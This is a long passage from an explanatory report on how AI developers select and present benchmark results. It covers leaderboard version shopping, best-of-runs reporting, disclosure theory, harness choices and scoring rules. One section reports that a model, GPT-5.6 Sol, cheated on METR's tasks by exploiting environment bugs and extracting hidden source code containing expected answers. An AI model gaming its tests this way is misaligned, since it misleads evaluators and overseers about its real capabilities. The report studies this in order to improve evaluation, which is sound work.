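Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say their suspicions began when Chatbot Arena seemed to show one of their own models too rarely. The strongest parts of the case are the submission counts and the experiment with identical models, neither of which depends on trusting either side's simulation.

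### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417. Its announcement, quoted by Willison, said the rating was for an "experimental chat version". That rating put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The publicly downloadable version was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the version on the leaderboard.

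LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version regularly gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in these comparisons. Its rating of 1417 was genuine, but the public could not download that version. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

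Meta's announcement did call the model an "experimental chat version", and the model's name on the leaderboard ended in "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta did not mention that the results differed from those of the freely available model. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also changed its rules.

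Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice president for generative AI, denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Even if that denial is entirely true, it doesn't address Meta's choice of version, because a model can earn an honest rating without having seen a test question and still not be the model on offer.

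Yann LeCun made his remark about fudged results and different models for different benchmarks in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

LeCun's senior post at Meta makes his account more credible, but he was leaving to found his own company, and he names no benchmarks in the remarks quoted by The Decoder. His description fits the leaderboard episode, in which the chat rating came from a different version than the one offered for download. It could also mean that Meta mixed versions across the rest of its results table, which would be worse. No public information shows which he meant.

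The Llama 4 case came to light because people could download the model and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. Outsiders can't make that comparison when a company offers a model only through its own servers. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the version on Chatbot Arena is the one customers get.

### Choosing among runs and parts of a benchmark

Even after settling on one model and one benchmark, a developer can also choose which run to report. Over Tern's five runs through its 200 bugs, only 60 bugs were solved in some runs but not others, with 160 successes in 300 attempts. If each attempt at those 60 bugs succeeds independently with a probability of 53%, the number solved in a run has a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.53 × 0.47) = 3.9 bugs, or 1.9 percentage points.

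The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so Norvane could expect its best run to score about 66% instead of 64%. This distortion is much smaller than Tern's 78% under pass@5, but it is harder to notice because a best run's score looks the same in a report as an ordinary run's. An auditor should ask how many complete runs the producer made and what their average was.

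Reporting results on only part of a benchmark can make a method look better than it is. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a large collection of datasets for classifying time series, criticizes researchers for often reporting results on a subset without giving a reason. One paper it cites used 22 datasets from the archive, and another used 48 of 85. To show the danger, it introduces a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of each series before comparing two series by an ordinary measure of distance. The method was no improvement across all the datasets, but it clearly beat the standard method on every one of twenty that the authors picked.

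The authors do not accuse the other researchers of having done this, but they object that a reader cannot rule it out unless the researchers explain their choice. A good reason is one the producer could have written down before seeing any scores. OpenAI said it omitted 23 SWE-bench Verified problems from the GPT-5 result because they would not run reliably, which comes close to meeting that standard.

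### Tests an outsider can run

The easiest test is to put a launch post beside the producer's previous one and beside those of its rivals. Suppose Norvane releases Tern 2 a year after Tern, and an auditor finds these four differences and similarities:

| Benchmark | In Tern's post | In Tern 2's post | Rivals that report it | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Yes | No | 0 of 4 | 98% |
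| Software bugs | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | 81% |
| Long documents | Yes | No | 3 of 4 | 62% |
| Spreadsheets (Norvane's own test) | No | Yes | 0 of 4 | 55% |

Norvane has dropped two benchmarks, but only the omission of the long-document test needs an explanation. The mathematics test is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to 100% for it to hardly distinguish them, and all four rivals have dropped it too. Scores on the long-document test are still well below 100%, and most rivals report them. The auditor should ask Norvane for its result or have someone else run the test. If Tern scored 51% and Tern 2 scores 44%, the omission has hidden a decline, but if Tern 2 scores 58%, Norvane may have left the result out for lack of space. The spreadsheet score shows how well Tern 2 does on that test, but without any rival's score it cannot support a claim that Tern 2 is better.

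Developers can reasonably drop a saturated test. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 98% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a one-point lead may be due to chance. Reporting old benchmarks also leaves less room for newer ones that are closer to what customers now do with a model. Baack and colleagues found that mentions of mathematics and coding benchmarks declined during 2025, while those of tests for agents increased. An auditor who treated every dropped benchmark as suspicious would push developers to keep reporting scores that are no longer very informative.

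Saturation is easy to verify because the best scores are public, but verifying that a benchmark is faulty takes more work. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. It reported that about 29% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the review. They conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little influence on its popularity.

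That conclusion may be a little hard on the developers. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so if the same error rate applies to all of those questions, about 5% of the exam is affected, and a developer could reasonably keep using it. But the episode weakens the general defence that developers choose benchmarks for their quality. If a developer drops a test because of its faults, an auditor can check whether anyone had documented those faults before the new model's results came in, and whether the developer still advertises other tests with similar problems. The developer can remove most of the doubt by publishing the score one last time with a note about the faults.

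Comparing lists is easy for releases from 2025, because Baack and colleagues have published their dataset and a tool for browsing it. But if every developer leaves out the same unflattering benchmark, comparing their lists won't reveal the omission.

A fixed panel of benchmarks addresses selective reporting. Someone other than the developers chooses the benchmarks in advance, runs every new model on all of them and publishes every score, leaving a visible blank wherever a test could not be run. This outside tester has to do the runs and pay for them because launch posts alone cannot supply such a panel. Even AIME 2025 was absent from more than half of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed.

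The panel's maker can choose benchmarks badly, and developers will tune their models to any panel that becomes influential. The benchmarks will also become saturated. The maker should therefore announce replacements before the next models arrive and run the old and new benchmarks side by side for a while. Otherwise a change in the panel could raise or lower a developer's rank without any change in its models.

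For leaderboards, the auditor should ask how many versions a developer submitted before it published one. A rating of 1400 is weaker evidence when it is the best of 27 submissions than when it comes from a single submission, but the ranking doesn't show the difference. The auditor should also ask whether the version on sale is exactly the one that earned the rating and, where possible, have the released version rated again.

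Singh and colleagues propose that a leaderboard permanently publish every version's score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model still in development. A limit of three would reduce the gain from luck but not remove it, since the best of three equally good versions still scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. Rating the chosen version only on votes cast after its release would remove that gain. This would not help rivals who had fewer versions to choose from, so the leaderboard would still need to publish the number of submissions.

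## What a reader can infer from selected results

A reader who knows how a producer chooses which results to report can correct for that selection with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a buyer thinks that Norvane's next model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good model passes a certain kind of test with probability 0.8, and a bad one with probability 0.4. Norvane runs one test and reports a pass. The probability that the model is good rises to

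(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

Now suppose that Norvane privately runs five such tests and publishes a single pass if it gets at least one. A good model yields a pass to publish with probability 1 − 0.2^5, or 0.9997, and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or 0.92. The same pass now raises the buyer's belief only to

0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.92) = 0.52.

"The model passed the test" is true in both cases, but a reader can infer almost nothing from it in the second, because Norvane could nearly always have written it.

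| What the buyer sees and knows | Probability that the model is good |
|---|---|
| One pass, from the only test | 0.67 |
| One pass, selected from two hidden attempts | 0.60 |
| One pass, selected from five hidden attempts | 0.52 |
| One pass, from either one attempt or five, with equal probability | 0.58 |
| One pass and four failures, all published | 0.02 |

A buyer who knows the reporting rule isn't wrong on average, but she learns less from a selected result than from an unselected one. The table also shows that if she can't tell whether Norvane ran one test or five, she estimates 0.58, which is too low for a producer that ran one test and too high for one that ran five.

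These figures assume that the attempts are independent once the model's quality is fixed. If all five attempts always passed or failed together, a pass selected from five would be as strong evidence of the model's quality as a pass from a single attempt.

### Why silence can count against a producer

Under some conditions, a producer can't gain from hiding results, because of a process economists call unravelling. For example, four companies might have models that score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on the same test, and buyers might know that every company has a score. If all four stayed silent, buyers would expect 75 from each, so the companies with 90 and 80 would do better to publish. Buyers would then expect 65 from the two silent companies, so the one with 70 would publish too. Only the company with 60 would have no reason to publish, and buyers could work out its score anyway.

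Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News* and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. A salesman has data about a product and can conceal any of it but can't misreport it. The buyer then decides how much to buy. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own, given its beliefs), the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds.

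Milgrom also covers cases where space is limited, as it is in launch posts. If the buyer can take in only a few results, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the best ones and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. The company that published six of its twelve benchmarks reported leads of +6, +5, +4, +4, +3 and 0 points. A reader who knew that there were twelve, and regarded them as comparable, would conclude that none of the missing six showed a lead. The average over all twelve could then be at most 22/12, or about 1.8 points. The true average was 0.3, so an estimate of 1.8 would still be too generous, but it would be much closer than the published average of 3.7.

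All of this requires the reader to know how many results exist. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but left that to others.

### When readers don't know which tests were run

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business. In the model that later writers took from him, as Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) describe it, a firm may or may not have observed a piece of information. Silence can then mean bad news or no news, so a firm withholding bad news looks the same as one with nothing to report.

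A small calculation shows how much it can hide. Let scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that a company has run the test. Companies publish scores above some threshold t. The silent ones are a share 1 − p that never ran the test, with an expected score of 0.5, and a share p × t that ran it and scored below t, with an average of t/2. A company exactly at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t must equal the average score of the silent companies. Solving for t gives

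t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

If half of the companies have run the test (p = 0.5), the threshold t is 0.41, and every company with a lower score withholds it. The threshold falls to 0.24 at p = 0.9 and to 0.09 at p = 0.99, so even a 1% chance that a company has not run the test lets those with the worst scores stay silent. The threshold reaches zero, and full unravelling returns, only when buyers are certain that every company has a score.

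AI companies have a lot of this protection. Most readers of Chatbot Arena in early 2025 could not have known that Meta was testing 27 private versions, so they had no reason to hold the missing ratings against it. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that a firm sets a lower threshold for disclosure when investors are more likely to know whether it has information. A public list of the tests a company ran, even without the scores, should therefore lead it to disclose more of its bad scores.

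### Persuading with a test that hides nothing

A producer can also shape the reader's conclusion by choosing the test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion. In their theory, a sender designs an experiment and commits to reporting the result, whatever it is. The receiver knows all this and updates their beliefs correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and chooses how to investigate.

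*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 3 from buying a bad one. She therefore buys only if the probability that the product is good is at least 3/4. That probability starts at 1/2, so she never buys without a test. If the test is perfect, she buys half of the time.

The seller does best with a lenient test that every good product and a third of bad ones pass. A product then passes with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and one that has passed is good with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, which is just enough for the buyer to purchase it. No test can lead to more sales, because at least three quarters of the products she buys must be good and only half of all products are.

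The buyer's average gain is 1/2 × 1 − 1/6 × 3 = 0, the same as if there had been no test. The seller published every result and the buyer interpreted each one correctly, but the seller had set the test's difficulty to suit itself. A design auditor therefore has to ask why the producer chose a test, as well as whether the producer reported all the results.

### Two theories of hidden tests

Few AI companies commit to publishing every result. Two recent papers examine whether a producer that can secretly run extra tests is as persuasive as one that has made this commitment, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

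In Arieli and Stewart's model, all the tests are secret. The reader doesn't know how many the seller can run, only how likely each number is. In their example, the seller can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The seller picks a stricter test, which a good product still always passes but a bad one passes only 20% of the time. It runs this test as many times as it can and shows one pass if it gets any.

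Taken at face value, a pass would mean that the product is good with probability 1/1.2, or 0.83. But a bad product fails every attempt with probability

1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.8² + 1/8 × 0.8³ + ... = 2/3,

so it ends up with a pass to show a third of the time, exactly as under the lenient test. The buyer discounts the pass from 0.83 to 0.75 and buys. The seller makes as many sales as it would under full commitment, but secrecy has gained it nothing, because it needed a stricter test to make up for her suspicion. Arieli and Stewart prove that the seller can do this in a wide range of situations, provided it can always run at least one test and buyers have some response that deters it from showing anything unexpected.

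The first condition must hold with certainty in this example, because any chance that the seller has no test rules out the full-commitment result. A seller with a good product but no test has to stay silent, and silence can't lead to a sale. If it did, sellers with failed tests would stay silent too.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a producer that runs one public test and can then run secret ones. They find that the producer can do worse than it would under full commitment if two conditions hold: readers are unsure enough about how many secret tests it can run, and it would gain by showing more good news after the public test. In their main example, the buyer has three options, such as buying no licences, two or three. She buys none if the probability that the model is good is below 1/3, two if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if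 it is above 2/3.

Suppose the probability that Norvane's model is good starts at 1/4. Norvane's best public test is one that all good models and two thirds of bad ones pass. A pass raises the probability to 1/3, which is enough to sell two licences, so average sales are 1.5 licences. Now suppose there is an even chance that Norvane can also run a secret test that settles the question. It would publish that result only if the model is good, and would then sell three licences instead of two. Buyers who expect this will treat a missing second result as a bad sign. After a pass with no second result, the probability is only 1/5, so they buy nothing and the original plan fails.

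Under Dai and colleagues' formula, Norvane can sell at most 1.31 licences on average. That is well above the 0.75 it would sell if it always revealed the truth, but less than the 1.5 it would sell if it could rule out secret tests, so the option of testing in secret hurts Norvane. If buyers knew the maximum number of secret tests, this loss would disappear, because Norvane could use up its allowance on worthless tests and publish them all to prove that it was hiding nothing.

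The two papers make different assumptions about what a reader believes after seeing something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she can believe anything, so she may treat a model as bad even after seeing conclusive proof that it is good. That threat stops the producer from looking for such proof. Dai and colleagues require her to accept what the evidence has proved. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their condition for full success matches that of Dai and colleagues for producers that care only about what the reader does. In both papers, a seller facing a yes-or-no purchase can then do as well as under full commitment, because the seller can gain nothing more from a buyer who already says yes.

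Dai and colleagues' requirement seems closer to how people behave, since few buyers would ignore conclusive proof just because they hadn't expected to see it. Arieli and Stewart reply that an unexpected result may suggest that the producer can run more tests than the reader thought, and so may be hiding more. They also note that the two requirements coincide if no test can rule a possibility out completely, which is true of most benchmarks. But very strong evidence would still sway most readers, so the threat to disregard it isn't convincing in that case either.

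### Publishing the number of tests

In the first example, a pass raised the buyer's belief from 0.50 to 0.67. Learning that Norvane had selected the pass from five attempts lowered her belief to 0.52, canceling nearly nine tenths of the increase. The number of attempts can therefore matter about as much as the result.

The reported number of tests has to include everything that gave the producer another chance at a good result, such as other versions of the model, other prompts and repeated runs. It also has to be checkable, because if buyers took "we ran one test" on trust, a company that had run five would say it too. This is one reason for preregistration, in which the producer publishes a dated record, before a test, of what it will run and report.

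A single compulsory public test is not enough if private testing continues alongside it. Dai and colleagues were considering the drug industry, where companies register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. They cite Merck's delay in releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. A fixed panel of AI benchmarks would leave a similar gap if developers could add privately chosen results to it.

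Evaluators can be open about the number of tests without revealing the questions in advance. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator who wants developers to improve their models broadly. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, developers have no incentive to improve on anything else. Drawing tasks at random from a private pool can create that incentive, but each round reveals more of the pool. Using more tasks per round makes the scores steadier but reveals the pool faster, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of tasks.

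### Where real readers differ

These theories assume a reader who knows how often good and bad models pass and how likely each number of hidden tests is, and who works out the producer's best strategy. Someone skimming a launch post knows none of this. If she takes every published pass in the first example at face value, she will expect a third of the models with a published pass to be bad. The actual share is 48% when producers select from five attempts.

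Assuming the worst about silence can also be a mistake. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises field studies which found that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not disclose them either, while moderately good ones do, to stand out from worse ones. A customer who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would rank the best schools and the cleanest restaurants last. A leading AI developer may likewise leave out an easy benchmark because nobody doubts that its model would do well.

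## How test conditions and scoring rules change the result

Even a producer that publishes every benchmark it ran has to choose how to run each one, so one model can have many correct scores on the same benchmark. Tern's scores range from 48% to 78%, depending on the harness and on how many of its five attempts have to succeed. Some settings barely change a score, while others change it by tens of points, so it helps to know which to ask about first.

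### Prompts, tools and limits

Testers run even a simple multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond in different ways. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it and found that each used different instructions, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These differences may matter little, because scores ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied such settings, about as much as they varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Epoch AI adds that prompts mattered more for older models and can still matter in tests of agents.

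An agent's harness has much more influence, as the shifts of up to 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified showed. Epoch AI reviewed that benchmark and concluded that performance depends as much on the harness as on the model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Anyone comparing old scores with new ones would have mistaken the upgrade for progress in the models. Epoch AI reran key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

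Scores on this benchmark now have less room to shift in this way. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists seven models at 95% to 97%, all in the same simple harness, so a better harness could add only a few points to their scores.

The programming interface a tester uses to reach a model also affects its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap on a customer-service test between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's.

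Limits on time and computing can distort a score too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model it released in September 2026, includes a test of writing attacks on recently discovered browser flaws. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI calls this figure an artifact of the benchmark's limit of 300 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) and says Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

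Allowing more attempts raises a score in a similar way. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that the share of problems it solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. Counting every problem that any model had solved in any run gave 57%. That figure is accurate, but it combines results from different models and runs, so it doesn't describe any model that people can use.

Leaving out tasks need not do much harm if the tester measures the effect. Epoch AI drops 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its systems. It calculated that the same exclusions would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The exclusions could add at most 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other problem and none of the 16. But at least one earlier run solved 11 of the 16, so the true effect is probably far smaller.

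### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over test conditions began in December 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated o3 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored under 2%. Epoch AI's own result for the released model, published on 18 April 2025, was only about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

A TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana quotes three possible causes Epoch AI suggested for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing during the test, or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The problem set cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set contained the smaller one. If o3 solved a quarter of the 180 problems, or 45, it would have scored 15.5% (45/290) on the larger set even if it failed all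 110 additional problems.

The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a version of o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's and was close to the performance customers would get, but the 25% figure became famous through the demonstration.

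A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported over 32% when it prompted the model to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI listed much the same possible causes and said that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods. Without the settings, outsiders could not tell whether the higher score reflected a better harness or an inflated claim.

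### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for Astra in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
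| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

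ARC Prize opens its summary with both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, and their costs. It explains that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

OpenAI's launch post says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table omits the 62.7% that Astra scored with a different harness and lists the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score that TNW traces to the Standard harness. A footnote discloses that OpenAI used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and says that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. The footnote is accurate, but it doesn't identify the settings or mention that the choice of harness made a 37-point difference.

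The 99.9% is also the best of six results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so the change is consistent with OpenAI replacing the maximum-effort score with the highest one. OpenAI told Forlini that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, and it states in its post that all scores are "the maximum at any effort". ARC Prize's 62.7% is also the best of six results. Picking the best effort level gained Astra little in the adapter, where the scores span 3.2 points, but it matters more in the Standard harness, where they span 45.

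### Finished tasks and partial credit

Two testers can run a model the same way and still report very different scores if they count success differently. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the graders check an average of 27 points in each.

*RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a self-improving agent on the benchmark, defines the two usual scores. If sᵢ is the share of the credit, from 0 to 1, that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, then

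partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checks on every task has a partial score of 96% and a binary score of 0%. The binary score suits a user who needs the whole task done correctly, such as filing a claim. Partial scores can show progress long before an agent completes any task.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives both scores for the models available in June 2026. It also varies whether a model may take several actions per step (batched) or only one.

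| Model and setting | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% |

With batched actions, Opus 4.7 finishes more tasks than GPT-5.5 but scores slightly lower on partial credit. Neither lead is large for a test of 108 tasks, but a producer could pick whichever score put its model ahead. Batching helped Opus 4.7 finish more tasks without raising its partial-credit score, so a change in test conditions can affect the result under one scoring rule and not under another.

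In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra. The text of its post doesn't name the scoring rule, but a row label in the table identifies the figure as a partial score on the "offline set". A reader who compared it with the 20.6% from June would think that performance had more than tripled. June's best partial score, 54.8%, is a closer comparison, though not an exact one, because the offline set has only 82 of the 108 tasks. Epoch AI avoids this confusion by charting only binary scores and keeping the partial ones in its downloadable data.

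Several reports on OSWorld 2.0 also change the test. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard, whereas the official baselines mostly rely on the screen alone. It also uses the same language model as both agent and grader, which could affect the result slightly because model-based grading contributes 11.5% of the benchmark's total score. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a list of such results, Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading. Steel.dev warns that this score is not directly comparable with official runs. *RSIAgent* counted a task that failed during set-up as zero, which lowered its overall score by at most 1/82, or 1.2 points.

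The granularity check that exposed impossible averages in psychology also works on AI leaderboards. On Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has the top binary score, 44.33%. A single run of 108 tasks cannot produce that score, because finishing 47 tasks gives 43.52% and finishing 48 gives 44.44%. The only fraction with a denominator of 108 or less that rounds to 44.33% is 43/97, and reaching that score by averaging complete runs would take at least eight runs. The second-placed model, Muse Spark 1.3, has 39.25%, which fits 42/107.

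If the missing tasks did not run, and the leaderboard had counted them as failures, the lead would shrink from five points to one task, 43 to 42. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but an auditor could settle it by asking how many tasks each score covers. The leaderboard also has a second entry for Opus 5, at 31.43%, with the same effort level and tool setting, and the listed columns show no reason for the difference in score.

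Binary scores also depend heavily on whether the checker recognises a correct result. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them the agent had done the task but the checker wrongly rejected the result, and in another seven the task was broken. Together these were 15.3% of the runs reviewed (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). If a model scored 60% and the same share of its failures were checker errors, correcting them would raise its score by about four points. But Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, and correcting any wrongly accepted results might cancel some of that gain.

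### When a model cheats

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, faced a harder scoring problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, where length is how long a person would need. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in its usual harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

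| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length. It succeeds at six without cheating, fails at six without cheating, and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 6/20 = 30% if cheating counts as failure, 6/12 = 50% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 14/20 = 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are then, respectively, beyond the model's 50% time horizon, exactly at it, or well within it. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a 20-point change in the success rate can shift the horizon a lot.

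Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, although it may cheat more when a task is hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scorer, which is not what most customers want from it.

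The choice also changes how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR published all three estimates but said none was a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

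METR could compare the three rules only because it had looked for cheating. A producer that relies on an automatic scorer and never checks how the model got its answers counts every cheat that passes the scorer as a success, probably without deciding to.

### Rerunning a test across its settings

An auditor can test whether a published score depends on favourable settings by running the benchmark under every reasonable combination of settings and seeing where the published score falls among the results. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. A plot of the results sorted from lowest to highest, with the settings marked underneath, is usually called a specification curve.

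For Tern, the auditor might vary the harness, the reasoning budget and the treatment of eight bugs that didn't run reliably. Tern failed those eight in every setting. These scores are all for first attempts.

| Harness and reasoning budget | All 200 bugs | Without the eight unreliable bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Norvane's harness, long | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| Norvane's harness, medium | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Public harness, long | 58.0% | 60.4% |
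| Public harness, medium | 52.0% | 54.2% |

The first-attempt scores range from 52.0% to 66.7%, with a median of 59.7%. Norvane advertised 78%, 11 points above the highest. No reasonable first-attempt setting comes close to that, so the auditor would look for a different scoring rule and find that Norvane allowed five attempts.

If Norvane had advertised 66.7% instead, its score would be at the top of the range. A producer that picked one of the eight settings at random would get the top score one time in eight, so this result alone would prove little. With three benchmarks and eight settings each, the probability of reaching the top on all three by chance would be 1 in 512. Even then, the company may have had a good reason to use its best harness everywhere. The analysis measures how favourable the settings were, and the auditor has to find out separately why the producer chose them.

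In the grid, the choice of harness affects the score most. Averaged over the other settings, Norvane's harness adds 6.6 points, the long reasoning budget adds 5.6, and dropping the eight bugs adds 2.4. Each score should be an average over several runs, because chance alone can easily change Tern's score on a single run by two points.

The result depends on which settings the auditor considers reasonable. Including a harness that nobody uses would extend the range of scores downwards and make an ordinary score look inflated, while leaving out the public harness would make a tuned score look typical. The auditor should list the settings before running any tests and include only those that a competent tester might have chosen to support the same claim. Allowing five attempts per problem would suit an analysis of "Tern finds a working repair within five tries", but not one of "Tern solves nearly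 four in five problems".

ARC Prize's 12 scores for Astra are a real example of such a grid. The advertised 99.9% is the highest score. The median falls halfway between 62.7% and 96.7%, and there are no scores between those two. A single summary of the grid would therefore be misleading, so the auditor should report a separate range for each harness.

Full grids are expensive; the 12 runs cost about $358,500 in total. Starting from the published settings and changing one at a time costs less, but it can miss interactions between settings. An auditor who started from Astra's adapter result and varied only the reasoning effort would see the score change by at most 3.2 points and conclude that effort hardly matters, when it matters a lot with the Standard harness. Running the full grid on a random sample of tasks would reveal the interaction, but the scores would be less precise.

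### The case for a tuned harness

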